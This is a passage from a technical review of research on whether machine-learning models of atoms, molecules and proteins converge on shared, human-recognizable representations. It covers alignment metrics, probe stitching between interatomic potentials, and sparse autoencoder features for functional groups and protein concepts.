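Edamadaka and colleagues compared 59 models, including interatomic potentials, chemical language models, protein models and general-purpose language models. They tested the models on structures from two datasets of molecules, two of inorganic materials and one of proteins. They took the output of each model's last hidden layer, averaged it over the atoms where necessary, and computed CKNNA with k = 25, typically on 50,000 structures.

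Some of the agreement was between models that take different types of input. On QM9, a dataset of small organic molecules, networks trained only on SMILES strings partly agreed with interatomic potentials, which take three-dimensional coordinates. The agreement was strongest with the ORB family and higher than the best values previously found between language and vision models. Edamadaka and colleagues point out that QM9 makes agreement easier because its molecules are all close to their lowest-energy shapes. The pattern of bonds, which a SMILES string contains, therefore largely determines the geometry. Protein models that take sequences agreed with those that take folded structures almost twice as strongly as the best such pairs for small molecules. The abstract of an earlier version with 49 models, also titled *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation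 Models*, described the agreement across input types for molecules and materials as "modest", which seems fair.

The result closest to the Platonic representation hypothesis is that more accurate potentials had higher CKNNA with the most accurate network, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues measured accuracy by how well each potential predicted the energies of 1,000 inorganic structures from the OMat24 dataset. Potentials trained on different reference calculations have different zero points for energy, so before calculating the error, the researchers subtracted the part of each prediction that a linear function of the element counts could explain.

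Shared training data probably explains some of this trend across model families. UMA Medium's training data included OMat24, and other potentials trained on OMat24 should both predict that dataset's energies better and resemble UMA more, because they saw the same structures. But the same study also found the trend within single families. Larger versions of EquiformerV2 were more accurate and closer to UMA than smaller versions trained on the same data, which shared data can't explain.

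### Agreement on unfamiliar molecules

On OMat24, which resembles most of the potentials' training data, embeddings clustered by training data more than by architecture. For example, a network with the eSEN architecture trained on OMat24 was more similar to an EquiformerV2 network trained on OMat24 than to another eSEN network trained on a different set of crystals. The embeddings of less accurate models also differed from one another, so these models may have erred in different ways.

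The researchers then switched to OMol25, a dataset of larger and more varied molecules that most of the potentials had never seen. Energy errors rose, and the pattern reversed. Nearly all the models now contained much the same information, and they clustered by architecture.

Edamadaka and colleagues detected this with a measure called information imbalance. For each input, find its nearest neighbor in network A and look up how that neighbor ranks by distance in network B. With N inputs,

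Δ(A→B) ≈ (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbor in A)

If the nearest neighbors in A are also very close in B, Δ is near 0, and closeness in A is enough to predict closeness in B. If their ranks in B are random, they average N/2 and Δ is 1. Δ can differ between the two directions, so it can show that one network contains the information in another without the reverse being true. On OMol25, most pairs of potentials had a Δ near 0 in both directions.

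Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this high agreement as a collapse onto embeddings that leave out information needed to describe these molecules, though the agreement alone would look like excellent convergence. Suppose two networks embed an unfamiliar molecule using only its count of atoms of each element. They will agree about every pair of molecules, but each will give ethanol and dimethyl ether the same embedding. An agreement score alone can't show whether models capture the same information or omit the same information, so a study also needs to report accuracy or show that the embeddings separate cases that a crude summary would merge.

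Bangachev and colleagues argue that one can expect little alignment on inputs far from the training data, and cite work that uses poor alignment to detect such inputs. In Edamadaka and colleagues' results, CKNNA, which compares nearest neighbors, was lower on OMol25 than on OMat24, as this argument predicts, but distance correlation was, a little surprisingly, higher. The two measures would therefore give opposite signals to someone who used agreement between potentials to detect inputs far from the training data.

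MACE-OFF, the organic-molecule version of MACE, predicts QM9 energies well but aligns weakly with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it has settled into a local optimum, meaning a solution that works for these molecules but does not transfer. They note that an ORB-v3 potential does much better on GMTKN55, a more varied set of chemical problems. The weak alignment may instead arise because MACE-OFF learned only from molecules, while most of the potentials in the comparison learned only from inorganic materials. An alignment score doesn't show whether a model differs from the majority because it learned less or because it learned from more relevant data.

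### Seven potentials on a common map

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026, compared individual atoms instead of whole structures. They took seven potentials from the MACE, SevenNet and ORB families and saved embeddings for 282,847 atoms in 27,136 crystals. To put these in common coordinates, they chose up to 400 atoms as anchors, settling on 100 for most of the analysis, and described every other atom by its similarity to each anchor:

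zᵢ = [cos(eᵢ, a₁), cos(eᵢ, a₂), …, cos(eᵢ, a_K)]

Here eᵢ is an atom's original embedding, a₁ to a_K are the embeddings of the K anchor atoms in the same network, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The anchors are the same physical atoms for every network, so the new coordinates have the same meaning in each.

Li and Walsh found that the overall layouts matched well, with similarity scores above 0.86 among the MACE variants after rotating one map to fit another. Neighborhoods matched much less well, with Jaccard scores below 0.38 for every pair of networks. The Jaccard score is the number of shared neighbors divided by the number of distinct neighbors in the two lists combined. A score of 0.38 corresponds to sharing about 55 percent of neighbors. Neighborhood scores were close to zero between ORB-v3 and the potentials that build in rotational symmetry.

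The near-zero scores may be due more to the method than to ORB-v3. Li and Walsh report that neighbor overlap was considerably higher in the original embeddings, so converting to anchor coordinates removes some of it. Stepurko and Laulainen did not use anchors when they compared ORB-v3 with UMA-S, which also builds in rotational symmetry, and they found that the two networks shared a third of each atom's ten nearest neighbors.

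Global agreement without local agreement is also the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for vision and language models, which agreed on neighbors but not on distances. Bangachev and colleagues' idea that models share attributes but weight them differently explains the vision and language result, because objects with many attributes in common stay close together in every model while the larger distances change. In crystals, the element of each atom could produce the opposite pattern, because every potential receives it as input and it can dominate the overall layout. The potentials could still disagree about which of thousands of oxygen atoms in similar surroundings are closest to a given one, since that depends on much finer differences.

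Stepurko and Laulainen's results support this explanation. They compared the earliest layers of ORB-v3 and UMA-S using CKA, the global measure from the Platonic debate, and got 0.862. When they subtracted each element's average embedding from the embeddings of its atoms, the score fell to 0.004, so almost all of the apparent agreement came from atomic number. In the final layers, the same correction lowered CKA only from 0.617 to 0.358, so the trained networks' representations have more in common than their input. Both kinds of agreement were highest in the middle layers.

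As a control, Li and Walsh mapped a MACE network with random weights and found no recognizable chemical pattern. This rules out the anchor method creating the pattern by itself. But they tested only one untrained network and judged it from plots, and Stepurko and Laulainen's controls show how much information an untrained network can contain.

Agreement was weakest where structure alone distinguished two materials. Li and Walsh averaged the atoms in each crystal to get one vector per material. For an oxide of sodium, manganese, cobalt and nickel, most of the networks had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.87 with the largest MACE model. For the direction from one crystal form of titanium dioxide to another, the similarities ranged from 0.14 to 0.47. Averaging over atoms probably blurs the difference between the forms, as Li and Walsh suggest. Still, diamond and graphite are two crystal forms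 of carbon, so Yudkowsky's goal depends on the kind of distinction these networks agreed on least.

Kakar's article on the university's website, *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, describes the models as independently learning the same chemical patterns. This is right for the broad families of elements but overstated for the details of an atom's surroundings.

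### How much of one model another contains

Neighbor and layout scores treat two networks as different even if one only stretches the other's coordinates. Suppose atoms P, Q and R are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) in one network, so R is closest to P. A second network multiplies the second coordinate by ten, which moves R to (0, 10). Q is now closest to P, but dividing the second coordinate by ten recovers the first network's coordinates exactly.

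Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, therefore measured how well a linear map could rebuild one network's embeddings from another's. They scaled each network's embeddings to a total variance of 1, fitted the map on most of about 258,000 atoms and tested it on 1,000 others:

error(F→F′) = √(average of ‖x′ − Px‖²)

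Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the same atom in networks F and F′, and P is the fitted map. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is about as bad as guessing the average embedding. Across four potentials, MACE, UMA-S, PET-MAD and DPA-3.1, the average error was 0.66. The squared error is the share of the variance that the map misses, so a typical map recovered a little over half of the variance. When the researchers fitted a separate map to each small neighborhood, which allows for curved relationships, the average error fell to 0.37.

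Chorna and colleagues conclude that the potentials encode chemistry in significantly different ways, which does not surprise them. A network could in principle use one number for the energy and the others for unrelated facts about the structure, much as Allegro could divide energy in odd ways.

Training data and architecture both affected the result, but architecture mattered more. MACE networks trained on four different datasets could reconstruct each other's representations with an average error of 0.31, compared with 0.66 between different architectures. This seems to conflict with Edamadaka and colleagues' finding that training data matters more than architecture. However, the studies used different measures, and Chorna and colleagues' test set was deliberately diverse, so it may have contained many structures that were unfamiliar to some of the networks. Edamadaka and colleagues also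 found that architecture matters more for unfamiliar structures.

In the reconstruction test on organic structures, Chorna and colleagues could rebuild MACE-OFF's embeddings from those of MACE-MP, the version trained on inorganic materials, with an error of only 0.02. The error in the other direction was 0.36. MACE-OFF therefore contains a subset of the information in MACE-MP, so its weak alignment does not mean that it represents molecules idiosyncratically, at least compared with MACE-MP. Both networks encode the element of each atom, which makes some of the reconstruction easy, but this shared information alone does not explain the difference between the two directions.

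### Moving a probe between models

Rebuilding a whole embedding is a demanding test, because most of it may be irrelevant to any particular concept. Stepurko and Laulainen used a test called stitching, which is closer to what a person searching for a concept would want. They trained a linear probe on one network, fitted a linear map from a second network's embeddings into the first network's space, and applied the unchanged probe to the mapped embeddings. They measured the loss by comparing the probe's score on the mapped embeddings with its score on the first network's own embeddings.

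The final layers of ORB-v3 and UMA-S make a hard case. After removing the average for each element, the two networks shared only 0.248 of their nearest neighbors, or about two and a half out of ten, although chance would give 0.0025. A linear map also recovered only 40 to 50 percent of the remaining variation between atoms. Yet the probes mostly kept working:

| Property | Formula alone | Probe on UMA-S | Same probe on mapped ORB-v3 | Probe on ORB-v3 | Same probe on mapped UMA-S |
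|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy above hull (R²) | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Band gap (R²) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Bulk modulus (R²) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Crystal system (F1) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Probes trained on ORB-v3 lost at most 0.05 on each of the nine properties when applied to mapped UMA-S embeddings. In the other direction, probes lost less than 0.06 on eight properties and 0.09 on crystal system.

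The band gap result is weaker evidence of a shared representation, because the mapped embeddings predict band gap about as well as the chemical formula does. That comparison is rough, since the formula scores come from decision trees, which are more flexible than the linear probes. But both networks contain the formula in some form, so a probe that relied mainly on composition would still work after the mapping even if the networks shared nothing else. Energy above hull is much better evidence, because the formula predicts it poorly and the mapped embeddings predict it well. It is also the property in the table closest to what both networks learned to predict.

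That pattern is roughly what one would expect from the natural latents theorem. The theorem gives conditions under which one learner's variable must be a function of another's. A function can stretch, rotate or relabel its input, so two learners need not place the same atoms close together, and an overlap of 0.248 is not a counterexample. Chorna and colleagues' average error of 0.66 is not one either, because the theorem covers only the natural latent and the rest of each embedding can differ freely. The relevant test is whether particular concepts can be translated between models.

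Stitching is informative because it allows only linear maps between embeddings. Both networks start from the same complete list of atoms and positions, so if neither discards anything, some function will always connect their embeddings. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear map will. A useful next control would be to stitch a trained network to an untrained one. If energy above hull transferred nearly as well, the result would be little evidence of what the networks had learned.

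Two networks can also be translatable into each other without containing matching concepts. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, make this distinction for sparse autoencoders. Translation means rebuilding one network's embedding from the other's features, while concept consistency means that the same features are active in both, with the same strengths. The two would be equivalent if every embedding had only one possible description, but a sparse autoencoder has more features than its embedding has dimensions, so the same embedding can be described in several ways. With features for "right", "up" and "diagonal", for example, the point (1, 1) could be one step right and one step up, or a single diagonal step. In their experiments, training for either translation or concept consistency did not reliably produce the other.

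In ontology identification, a researcher who has found a bond probe in one potential might be able to transfer it to another by fitting a map between the two networks' representations, even if the new network has no single feature for bonds. Fitting the map requires a set of atoms that both networks have processed, which is easy to arrange, but the map is fitted only to those atoms and may not work for others.

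### From agreement between models to agreement with people

The natural abstraction hypothesis also claims that the shared concepts are human ones, and no score that compares two networks can test this. For example, two networks that represented each carbon atom only by its total bond order would agree perfectly, but neither would distinguish diamond from graphite. A carbon atom in diamond has four single bonds, for a total of 4, and one in graphite has three bonds of order about 1⅓, which also add up to 4.

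If a probe transfers between stitched networks, both networks contain the information needed to predict the property that people chose for the probe, such as a band gap. Separate probes had already shown this. Transfer doesn't show that either network represents the band gap as a distinct concept, because the human concept enters through the probe's labels.

Some of the evidence involves human concepts more directly. The potentials in Li and Walsh's study received atomic numbers but no information about the groups of the periodic table. Yet in all seven maps, the halogens lay close together, as did other groups, and fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine formed a smooth sequence. From calculated energies and forces, the networks learned the same families that chemists worked out in the nineteenth century from how elements react. This is a real match with a human concept, although Li and Walsh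 assessed it by looking at the maps rather than by calculating a score.

General-purpose language models offer an indirect comparison, since they learned from what people have written, including a lot of chemistry. Edamadaka and colleagues gave three of them SMILES strings and found that their embeddings aligned strongly with those of chemical language models, and aligned with those of interatomic potentials about as well as the chemical language models' did. The agreement may come from the SMILES strings themselves, which already specify atoms and bonds, and CKNNA doesn't show which properties make two molecules neighbors. The result therefore doesn't establish that the potentials have rediscovered the chemistry in textbooks.

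People can recognize matching features in different models by looking at images. Dhimoila and colleagues showed participants the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model and asked them to choose the matching feature in another. Participants did better when the researchers' alignment score was high, with odds of a correct choice 2.75 times those for models trained without any alignment. The same test would be harder with atoms, because participants would need to know some chemistry and might see only the patterns they had learned to look for.

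A more direct approach is to include the human description in the comparison. For astronomy, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Universe* to measure convergence against the physical parameters that astronomers already use for galaxies. The chemical version would describe each atom by the number of atoms bonded to it, the orders of those bonds and the group it belongs to, and treat this list as the embedding of one more model. Researchers could then remove element identity, measure how well the list can be reconstructed from each network's embeddings and the embeddings from the list, and subtract the scores of an untrained copy. If more accurate potentials had embeddings more similar to each other but no more similar to the chemists' list, that would be evidence for convergence and against human-compatibility.

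## Functional groups that appear as many overlapping features

A probe on a network's whole embedding can detect a concept even if no single part of the network corresponds to it. Ontology identification would be easier if one part did, because a designer could then point to "the carbonyl feature" much as Arbital's designers could point to type-6 objects in a hand-written model. Researchers usually look for such parts with sparse autoencoders. In chemical language models, these have produced features that match some rare functional groups almost perfectly, but common groups such as carbonyls and amides tend to spread over several overlapping features. How they spread depends partly on how researchers set up the autoencoder.

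### Single features as detectors

Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SMI-TED, a model that compresses a whole SMILES string into one embedding of 768 numbers and can decode the embedding back into a string. Their dictionary had 6,144 features, with 80 active for each molecule. For each of 14 functional groups, they looked for the single feature and the single neuron (one of the 768 numbers in the embedding) that best predicted whether a molecule contained the group.

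The features won for all 14 groups, but the scores need a baseline. A detector that answers "yes" for every molecule has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of molecules that contain the group. The table uses the shares in the autoencoder's training data:

| Group | Share of molecules | F1 of always answering "yes" | F1 of best neuron | F1 of best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
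| Carbon in a triple bond to carbon | 0.8% | 0.015 | 0.079 | 0.933 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.019 | 0.135 | 0.900 |
| Primary amine | 8.6% | 0.159 | 0.431 | 0.697 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.567 | 0.654 | 0.838 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.677 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

The best feature detects nitrate perfectly, while the best neuron is nearly useless for it. For carbonyl, the best feature scores only 0.01 higher than the best neuron, and neither does much better than always predicting "yes".

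The scores for rare groups are probably a little inflated. Each is the best result from five test folds, not the average, and there were eight times as many features as neurons to choose from. The best features for cyanamide and for peroxides, two other rare groups, both scored 0.667, or two thirds, a simple fraction typical of scores based on a handful of examples.

Comparing single units also favors features, because a network with 768 neurons has too few to reserve one for nitrate. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison on NovoMolGen, their own family of models. They trained one linear probe on all the features at a middle layer and another on all the neurons, then tested both on ten common functional groups. The feature probe scored higher for seven groups, by at most 0.034, and the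 neuron probe scored higher for three, by at most 0.003. For amides, the feature probe scored 0.993 and the neuron probe 0.960. So a linear probe could already read nearly all of this information from the neurons. The autoencoder gathers it into fewer units, which helps someone looking for a single unit but is little evidence about what information the network contains.

Cohen and colleagues also compared features with about 1,600 numerical descriptors that chemists calculate from a molecule's structure. The average descriptor had a correlation of at least 0.3 with 6.4 features, 66 neurons, and about one principal component (a direction along which the embeddings vary most). But the hundred strongest correlations between descriptors and components involved only three components, so each of those three represented many properties. For features, the hundred strongest correlations were spread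 over a hundred different features. The autoencoder therefore came closer to giving each unit one meaning, but it used several units for each property.

### Removing a feature

A feature that detects a functional group well might still have no effect on the model's output. To check, Cohen and colleagues set a feature to zero and decoded the altered embedding. In one example, zeroing a carbonyl feature replaced the carbonyl group with a five-carbon chain and left the core of the molecule intact. Zeroing an amine feature replaced the amine with a methyl group.

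This is direct evidence that the decoder relies on the carbonyl feature in that molecule, but the feature can't be the model's only representation of carbonyls. No feature scored above 0.745 as a carbonyl detector, so this one must miss many carbonyl groups, activate on molecules without any, or both.

In a larger test, the researchers removed each of 2,501 active features from up to 100 molecules. For 749 features, this produced new valid molecules. For the other features, the model returned the original molecule or an invalid string. Replacing single neurons with their average values never produced a different valid molecule. However, the two interventions differ in size, since removing a feature shifts many neurons at once. A better control would subtract a random vector of the same length.

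SMI-TED is also an easy case because it is trained to reconstruct the string from the embedding, so its decoder has to use whatever information the embedding contains about a carbonyl. A model trained for another purpose could contain the same information without using it.

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, tested a more abstract concept, valence, in a model that writes SMILES strings one character at a time. They checked whether the model tracks how many more bonds an atom can form, such as one more for a carbon that already has three. A linear probe for this number was correct 81 percent of the time at the first layer and 99 percent at the fourth. The string doesn't contain this number, so the later layers must compute it or something very close to it.

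When Varadi and colleagues pushed the embedding along the probe's direction, double and triple bonds became more likely and single bonds less likely, as expected. But even the strongest push raised the odds of a triple bond by only about 5 percent, and the model seldom output a different character. The model may store the count in several places, or the probe's direction may only partly overlap with the one the model uses, as Tiwari and colleagues found for true and false statements.

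### Shared parts, and features for spelling

Some of the overlap between features seems efficient. Kenneth and colleagues suggest that the C=O, C–N and C–O features MolFormer uses for amides and carboxylic acids let it represent many larger structures with the same few parts. Chemists do something similar when they describe an amide as a carbonyl attached to a nitrogen.

Kenneth and colleagues also found overlap in more complex properties when they trained linear probes on the features to predict how drugs behave in the body. For mutagenicity, the three most heavily weighted features respond to nitrogen-nitrogen bonds, nitro groups and azides, which toxicologists already treat as warning signs. But across the prediction tasks, removing the top three features hardly affected performance. It dropped clearly only when they removed 512 or more of the 3,072 features.

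Many other features concern the notation. In MolFormer's early layers, Kenneth and colleagues found features whose activity rises or falls steadily along the string. One is strongest on carbons near the end, whatever they are attached to. Other features are active on every character except one type, such as carbon. The feature that excludes carbon doesn't match the chemical category of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen), because it also responds to brackets and digits. The researchers think such features may be artifacts of a small dictionary.

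Varadi and colleagues traced part of how their model handles SMILES notation. SMILES writes a ring by putting the same digit on the two atoms that close it, so cyclohexane is C1CCCCC1. At the closing digit, one attention head (a component that lets one position in the string draw information from others) draws information from the matching opening digit. A different head has more influence on the model's output. Disabling it cut the share of valid molecules to 25 percent, compared with 90 percent after disabling a random head. Disabling a third head, which matches parentheses, cut the share to 64 percent. These heads are real structure inside the model, but they handle a notation that people invented, and a network that receives atomic coordinates would not need them.

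The notation also affects how the model represents a molecule. Ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC, and a model that had learned about molecules should treat the two alike. Kenneth and colleagues rewrote 20,000 molecules in up to five alternative spellings each, and separately damaged the standard spellings to make them invalid. The valid rewritings generally changed MolFormer's features more than the damage did, probably because a damaged string keeps most of its characters in the usual order.

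To test whether the position features caused the large differences in other features, the researchers reran the rewritten strings with the position features set to their values for the standard spelling. Doing this at layers 1, 3 and 6 removed nearly all the large differences at layers 9 and 12. Correcting layer 1 alone made the differences at layer 3 worse, so the position features matter, but not in a simple way. Replacing an equal number of other features would show how much of the improvement was specific to position.

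MolFormer was trained on only one standard spelling of each molecule, so training never required it to separate the molecule from its spelling. Its sensitivity to spelling is therefore better evidence of what this training data allowed than of what learners in general converge on.

### Why a larger dictionary produces an amide feature

The same embeddings can yield either parts or wholes, depending on the dictionary, so Kenneth and colleagues' result does not establish that MolFormer itself represents amides as parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain this with colored shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Six features, one for each of three colors and three shapes, can describe any combination, but each object needs two active features. If there are instead nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", each object needs only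 one. A sparsity penalty therefore favors the nine features, even though they add no information.

For a chemical version, suppose the embedding of a carbon atom contains one unit of direction u if it has a double bond to oxygen, one unit of v if it has a single bond to nitrogen, and one unit of w if it has a single bond to oxygen. The three directions are perpendicular. A ketone carbon is then u, an amine carbon v, an alcohol carbon w, an amide carbon u + v and an acid carbon u + w. The autoencoder minimizes

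L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the score of feature i, every score is zero or positive, and λ is 0.1. Each feature's direction has length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by using longer directions and smaller scores.

Separate C=O and C–N features reconstruct an amide carbon's embedding exactly with two scores of 1, for a penalty of 0.2. A single amide feature along (u + v)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, with one score of √2 and a penalty of 0.14.

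Now take 100 carbon atoms: 30 in amides, 20 in acids, 20 in ketones, 20 in amines and 10 in alcohols. Ignoring a slight shrinkage of the scores that the penalty causes, the totals are:

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C=O, C–N, C–O | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| C=O, amide, C–O | 10.0 | 12.7 | 22.7 |
| C=O, C–N, C–O, amide, acid | 0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

A dictionary with room for only three features does best with the parts, because without C–N it would describe amines badly. Adding the wholes improves the dictionary once there is room for five. The network is the same in every row. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but its training favors wholes for a similar reason. An amide feature uses one of the K places instead of two, which leaves the other free to reduce the error elsewhere.

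In the five-feature dictionary, the broad C=O feature has split into separate features for ketones, amides and acids. The original C=O direction is still there, but it is now active only on ketones because the amide and acid features cover its other cases. This is called absorption, where a general feature stops responding to examples that a more specific feature covers. As a carbonyl detector, the C=O feature still has a precision of 1, but its recall has dropped from 1 to 20/70, so its F1 is 0.44. It would fail Kenneth and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, and a researcher would probably label it "ketone" even though its direction has not changed.

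Absorption could help explain Cohen and colleagues' results, since carbonyls occur inside many larger groups and nitrate is a distinctive group. The number of active features may also explain why Kenneth and colleagues found features for parts of functional groups. Their autoencoder could use 128 features for a single character of the string, whereas Cohen and colleagues' had 80 for a whole molecule. There is little pressure to merge C=O and C–N when so many features can be active, and a lower limit might well have produced an amide feature from the same MolFormer embeddings.

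In the embedding of a single carbon atom, C=O and C–N together mean an amide, but in the embedding of a whole molecule they don't necessarily, because the molecule could have a ketone at one end and an amine at the other. An autoencoder for whole molecules may need an amide feature just to tell these cases apart.

### Dictionaries of different sizes and from different starting points

Leask and colleagues found the same effects in general-purpose language models. They trained dictionaries of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and compared two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

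Larger dictionaries contained both new features and near-duplicates of features in smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Leask and colleagues also cite earlier work on a different model, in which a larger dictionary had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Some of the near-duplicates resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, as an amide feature would resemble features for both C=O and C–N.

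To break combined features into their parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the feature directions, so they may miss some of what the Einstein feature represents. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether such a list exists.

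Even with the dictionary size fixed, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, can produce a different set of features, according to Varadi and colleagues' summary of Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). The carbon example shows how this could happen. With room for four features, adding "amide" to the three parts gives a loss of 13.2, and adding "acid" gives 13.8. Amide is the better choice, but a run that starts close to "acid" could get stuck there, and real dictionaries have thousands of such near-ties.

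Varadi and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for their chemical model, though they did not vary the seed on its own. At the second layer, 72 percent of the features in the smallest dictionary had a nearly identical direction in one four times as large. At the last layer, only 27 percent did, but the features there still resembled their closest matches in the larger dictionary far more than random directions would.

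Another of their comparisons is less favorable to sparse autoencoders. They measured how well the best unit in each representation matched the characters belonging to a functional group, using a score that amounts to a correlation. As a baseline, they rotated the embedding at random and used the resulting directions as units. For nitriles, the best sparse feature scored 0.44 and the best random direction 0.01. For amides, the random direction scored higher, 0.49 to 0.22, and it also scored higher for ketones and three other groups out of the 31 tested.

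The scoring method partly explains the low results. In a string of 30 characters, a feature that responds perfectly to just one of an amide's three main atoms would score only 0.56. But a method that had found the model's own unit for "amide" should still beat a random direction. The unrotated embedding also scored 0.00 for every group, which is hard to reconcile with 0.49 for a random rotation of the same numbers, so these comparisons need checking.

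### Three readings of feature splitting

If splitting is an artifact of the tool, the number of features per functional group is weak evidence about the network and even weaker evidence about the world. The carbon example shows that splitting can occur with no change in what the network represents, and the dependence on seeds also suggests that splitting is an artifact. If so, finding amides split across several features is not evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, and finding a perfect nitrate feature is only weak evidence for it. Probes with proper controls, transfer of probes between models, and interventions provide better evidence.

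A more favorable reading is that splitting follows a real hierarchy. Chemists also have broad and narrow concepts. Amides are one kind of carbonyl compound, and lactams are cyclic amides. Varadi and colleagues found a feature that responds much more to fluorine on aromatic carbons than to other fluorine, a distinction that medicinal chemists make too. Natural abstractions could exist at every level, as Hendry argues for molecular structures, and a larger dictionary would reveal more of the levels.

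If so, the finer features should pick out the same atoms however someone spells the molecule. Varadi and colleagues measured how much the set of active features for a molecule overlapped between its standard spelling and another one, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Layer | Smallest dictionary | Middle dictionary | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
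| Last | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Larger dictionaries are more stable at the second layer, as the hierarchy reading predicts, but much less stable at the last layer. The instability there suggests that many of the finer features distinguish positions in the string rather than kinds of molecule. This model predicts the next character from the ones before it, so its last layer has to depend on the order of the string. The hierarchy reading may therefore hold for the early layers but not the late ones.

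The interpretation least favorable to natural abstractions is that no units are privileged. The embedding would then contain C=O, C–N and amide as equally good directions, and choosing among them would be a matter of convenience. This would count against Wentworth's suggestion that a rough indication is enough to pick out a natural abstraction. Someone who pointed at an amide could mean the whole group, the carbonyl or the carbon–nitrogen bond, and the network's internal structure would not determine which. It would not contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which guarantees only that certain information is present.

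Current studies of chemical models can't rule this reading out, but it seems too pessimistic for amides, because an amide differs chemically from the sum of its parts. The nitrogen in an amine readily picks up a proton. The nitrogen in an amide hardly does, because it shares electrons with the neighboring carbonyl. If a network represents this, the embedding of an amide carbon should be

x = u + v + r

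where r is whatever is special about the combination. An amide feature would then reduce the reconstruction error as well as the penalty, and Leask and colleagues' test would count it as new information instead of a duplicate. If r is zero, "amide" is only a convenient abbreviation inside that network.

The size of r probably depends on what the network was trained to predict. A model that fills in missing characters can do well by learning which atoms tend to follow C(=O), so the amide's special chemistry is of limited use to it. That chemistry matters more for an interatomic potential, because the shared electrons also hold the amide group flat, and a network that treated the C=O and C–N bonds as independent would get the energy of a twisted amide wrong.

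## Protein features that match no known label

Protein language models are easier to check against human concepts than chemical language models are, because biologists have Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of UniProt. In the studies that compare model features with Swiss-Prot and allow an estimate, most features match none of its labeled concepts. The unmatched features might represent concepts that biologists don't have, but there are several more ordinary explanations.

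### Counting the matches

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM2 network. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied a larger ESM2 network and compared features with protein families from InterPro, another public database. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version with three billion parameters.

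| Study | Parameters in ESM2 | Features per dictionary | Human concepts | Threshold | Features matched | Features left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | 8 million | 10,240 | 433 from Swiss-Prot | F1 above 0.5 | Under 20% | Over 80% |
| Adams and colleagues | 650 million | 4,096 | InterPro families | F1 above 0.7 | Charted by layer | Include generic features |
| Parsan and colleagues | 3 billion | 20,480 | 476 from Swiss-Prot | F1 above 0.5 | At most 13% | At least 87% |

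Simon and Zou's abstract gives a higher figure, up to 2,548 matching features per layer, or a quarter of the dictionary. But their method counts feature-concept pairs, so a feature that matched two concepts probably counted twice. Parsan and colleagues report 2,677 such pairs for their best dictionary. Even if every pair involved a different feature, only 13 percent of that dictionary's features would have a match.

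Adams and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether a feature's activity predicts membership in one protein family. A feature that fails this test may still be easy to interpret. For example, one of their features responds to stretches of protein with no fixed shape, called disordered regions, in many unrelated families.

MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes another study, by Gujral and colleagues (2025) in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The article gives only example sizes, in which 480 numbers per protein expand to perhaps 20,000 features. It doesn't give a threshold for a match or say how many features matched no known label. The language model Claude compared the features with what biologists knew about each protein and described them in plain English. The features most often matched protein families and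 certain functions, such as metabolic processes. Simon and Zou had posted their study using sparse autoencoders on protein language models in 2024, although the article calls the Gujral study the first to do so.

Parsan and colleagues found features for 233 of their 476 concepts, or 49 percent, but 13 percent of the features in the dictionary matched a concept. The second figure gives less support to the idea that networks and people share an ontology, because most of the dictionary falls outside the biologists' vocabulary.

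### How the rules change the share

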